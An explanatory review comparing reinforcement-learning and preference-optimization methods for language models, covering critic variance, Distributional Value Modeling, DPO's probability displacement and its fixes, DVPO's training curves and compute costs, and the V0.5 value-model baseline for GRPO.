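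Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy is right half the time. Around a perfect prompt-level value of 0.5, the reward has a variance of 0.25. Suppose also that halfway through, half of the answers have a 70% chance of being right and the rest have a 30% chance. A perfect token-level value would then reduce the variance to 0.21. This gain of 0.04 disappears if the token-level critic's mean squared error is 0.04 or more. The critics that Shan and colleagues trained on mathematics had errors of 0.051 to 0.058.

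A prompt-level value also has errors, but the network has to learn only one number per prompt, and every answer to the prompt helps train it. A token-level critic is most useful when the outcome becomes clear well before the end of the answer, such as after an obvious mistake. It helps little near the start, because the first tokens provide little information about how the answer will turn out.

### Predicting a range of values when rewards are noisy

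Distributional Value Modeling is designed to make a token-level critic less sensitive to wrong rewards. The critic predicts 200 quantiles of the possible return for each token instead of a single value. To suppress noise, Zhu and colleagues use a loss that discourages a wide spread among the lowest quantiles. The loss preserves the spread among the highest quantiles, which may indicate rare good answers. The critic keeps updating while the policy trains, as PPO's does.

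The method calculates an advantage for each quantile of this distribution and trains the policy on their average. Because the advantage formula is linear, this equals the advantage PPO would calculate from the average value. Any benefit must therefore come from how the new loss changes the average value.

In the dialogue test, an imperfect reward model scored the answers. The average score across five domains was 86.3% before training, 28.8% after GRPO, 85.2% after PPO and 86.8% after Distributional Value Modeling. Distributional Value Modeling avoided GRPO's collapse but raised the average by only 0.5 points over the starting model.

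For mathematics and science, Zhu and colleagues treated the most common of the model's own five answers as correct, so some rewards were wrong. After training on mathematics, Distributional Value Modeling averaged 66.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, while PPO averaged 58.4%, the same as the starting model. AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, accounts for 5 points of this 8.1-point lead.

The advantage over PPO also depends on the setting that controls the constraints on high and low values. After training on science, the method averaged 39.6% across seven tests, compared with 37.3% for PPO. The average fell to 37.4% when Zhu and colleagues doubled this setting, and to 36.4%, below PPO, when they reduced it to zero.

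The dialogue test compared the models after a limited number of training steps because some methods got drastically worse with more training. This limit makes the comparison possible, but the results don't show the decline after long training. The published scores also don't include the spread between seeds, and DPO is not among the baselines.

### How DPO fails

DPO has no critic, but it can make both answers in a pair less probable while the gap between them grows. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this with Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.35 and that of preferred answers by 11.90. A fall of 11.90 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, but in a 100-token answer each token's probability falls by only 11% on average.

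Much of the lost probability can go to text the model already favours. Suppose the next token is A with probability 90%, B with 9% and C with 1%, and the rejected answer continues with C. A gradient step of size 1 to reduce C's log-probability lowers C's logit by 0.99, but also raises A's by 0.90 and B's by 0.09. A rises to 95.6% and B falls to 4.3%, although the data contain nothing against B. If a preferred answer uses B in a similar context, the update can make that answer less likely too, because the network uses the same weights in both contexts.

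*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can shift probability in this way towards outputs that were likely from the start. In its experiment, DPO made the preferred answers more probable, but also the output the model was most likely to give before training. This unwanted shift therefore doesn't always make preferred answers less probable.

A fall in an answer's probability isn't always a mistake, either. In the Canberra example, "Not sure" would usually beat "It's Sydney", but the optimal policy lowers the probability of "Not sure" from 0.50 to 0.39 because "It's Canberra" is better still. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the current policy implies. But this is unlikely to explain Mouiche and Bahi's result, since the log-probability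 of unrelated answers also fell, by 27.55.

The simplest fix adds supervised training on the preferred answer. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this supervised term can dominate training. At common settings, it raises the preferred answer's probability with at least ten times the weight of the DPO term, and DPO's share shrinks further as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, but the loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero.

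Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its current and reference probabilities. This limits how much the loss can fall by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. With equal weights and a single pair, the preferred answer's probability can't fall below half its reference value as long as the loss falls at every step. The loss is still lowest when the policy always gives the preferred answer, so if the only pair were "Not sure" (preferred) and "It's Sydney" (rejected), the policy would end up always writing "Not sure".

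Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected answer once its tokens have become improbable. At their settings, the rejected answer's log-ratio keeps more than 99% of its weight when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 20%, half at 10%, and less than 1% near zero. They compared Gate-DPO with other changes to the loss on the same model and data. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned model.

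| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Cal-DPO removed most or all of the fall without a gate. Both give the policy a finite target, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. VCB, DRO and QRPO also have finite targets, so they may avoid much of this problem, but Mouiche and Bahi did not test them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the objective measures distance from the reference model.

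The table overstates how much a typical DPO run would degrade, because Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six passes over the data. Mao and colleagues, for example, made one. A higher probability for preferred answers also doesn't guarantee better writing, so a stability test should report win rates alongside changes in that probability.

### DVPO's training curves and KL settings

Huang and colleagues' evidence for DVPO's stability is a set of reward curves for the two base models. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DVPO's reward peaked near step 800 and PPO's at step 1,250. With the 3-billion-parameter model, DVPO's reward peaked at step 350 and PPO's at step 600.

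These curves suggest that DVPO learns faster at the settings the two methods shared. They are weaker evidence of stability, because the paper doesn't report how many seeds they cover. A faster rise in reward could also mean that the policy moved away from the reference model faster, and the curves don't show the KL divergence.

PPO's peak in the larger run may not be a true peak. The paper lists a batch size of 8 and about 10,000 training prompts. If each step used eight prompts, the first pass through the data would end at about step 1,250, and PPO's reward might have kept rising with more training.

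Huang and colleagues trained DVPO with three KL strengths to test its sensitivity to settings. The scores at a strength of 0.05 match their main results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| KL strength | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.50 | 37.5 | 41.66 |
| 0.05 | 7.72 | 39.2 | 42.59 |
| 0.10 | 7.73 | 38.6 | 40.96 |

The two win rates change by less than 2 points over a tenfold range, and all three versions score above PPO on every benchmark. DVPO therefore doesn't seem to need careful tuning of this setting. But there is no matching test for PPO, so the table doesn't show whether DVPO is less sensitive than PPO. The MT-Bench score of 8.50 is odd because it is 0.78 higher than the score at the default setting, a larger difference than the one between DVPO and any trained baseline.

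### Memory, time and costs left out

Huang and colleagues measured memory and time on eight A100 GPUs, starting from the base models.

| Method | 8B, memory per GPU (GB) | 8B, seconds per step | 3B, memory per GPU (GB) | 3B, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.0 | 70.2 | 41.4 | 23.0 |
| ReMax | 61.2 | 66.0 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| GRPO | 64.4 | 57.9 | 28.2 | 22.2 |
| DVPO | 60.5 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 |

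DVPO used 23% less memory than PPO at 8 billion parameters and 34% less at 3 billion, so the paper's claim of a 30–40% saving holds only for the smaller model. Most of the saving comes from not training a critic, and ReMax and GRPO don't train one either. DVPO used only slightly less memory than GRPO and, on the smaller model, slightly more than ReMax.

DVPO's advantage in time is clearer. At 8 billion parameters, a DVPO step took 32% less time than a PPO step and 17% less than a GRPO step. Some of these differences may depend on the software, since ReMax took longer per step than GRPO on both models even though it needs only two answers per prompt and GRPO generated five.

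Multiplying the time per step by the number of steps to the highest reward gives about 11 hours for DVPO and 24 for PPO on the larger model, and 1.3 and 3.8 hours on the smaller one. These figures exclude the time to train DVPO's value model and PPO's reward model. Huang and colleagues say that training either one takes about the same resources. If each took ten hours, DVPO's time saving on the larger model would shrink from 56% to 40%.

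The overhead could be higher in practice. In the instruction-tuned experiments, DVPO needed a new value model in addition to the existing reward model, UltraRM, which PPO could have used directly. But if one value model works for several policies, it needs to be trained only once.

Neither of the paper's tables on resource use includes DPO, which would probably have used the fewest resources per run. But DPO's scores in the instruction-tuned comparison likely come from Meng and colleagues, who generated about 300,000 answers to build their preference pairs. One pass over DVPO's 10,000 prompts generates 10,000 answers. A comparison that starts with the finished pairs would therefore leave out most of DPO's computation.

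### Using a value model to save samples

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, use a frozen value model to reduce the number of answers that GRPO needs per prompt. The model predicts how often the policy will solve a problem, and the method blends this prediction $V$ with the average reward $\bar v$ of $k$ sampled answers:

$$b=w\bar v+(1-w)V,\qquad w=\frac{d}{d+1/k},\qquad d=\max\!\big(0,(\bar v-V)^2-1/k\big).$$

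The baseline $b$ replaces GRPO's group average. Rewards are +1 or −1, so the average of $k$ rewards has a variance of at most $1/k$. If this noise could explain the difference between the prediction and the sample average, the method uses only the prediction.

Suppose the value model predicts 0.5, which means a 75% success rate, and the policy writes four answers. If two are right, their average is 0, which is within the allowed noise of the prediction, so the baseline stays at 0.5. If all four are wrong, the weight on the sample average rises to 0.89 and the baseline falls to −0.83. Each answer still has a negative advantage, whereas GRPO would learn nothing from four wrong answers. The full method would also generate more answers, up to a maximum of 16, to check the prediction.

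Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on six mathematics benchmarks and found that fixed groups of four and eight answers beat GRPO with groups of 16. They adjusted the number of prompts so that every version generated the same number of answers per step. Training with groups of one or two failed to converge, because one unlucky answer could make the method reject a good prediction.

The comparison gives $V_{0.5}$ two advantages. GRPO had a small KL penalty, while $V_{0.5}$ had none. The value model was also trained on earlier GRPO runs of the same Qwen3-4B model, so the test doesn't show how well the value model would work with a policy outside its training data. Zhang and colleagues did not include PPO or DPO in the comparison.

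Training the value model took 128 GPUs for about 40 hours, or about 5,120 GPU-hours. The 32 GPUs used for policy training would need about 160 hours for the same amount of compute. The total excludes the GRPO runs that supplied the training data, each with more than 200 checkpoints and about 20,000 answers per checkpoint. The saving in samples can offset this compute only if the value model is used in many later training runs.
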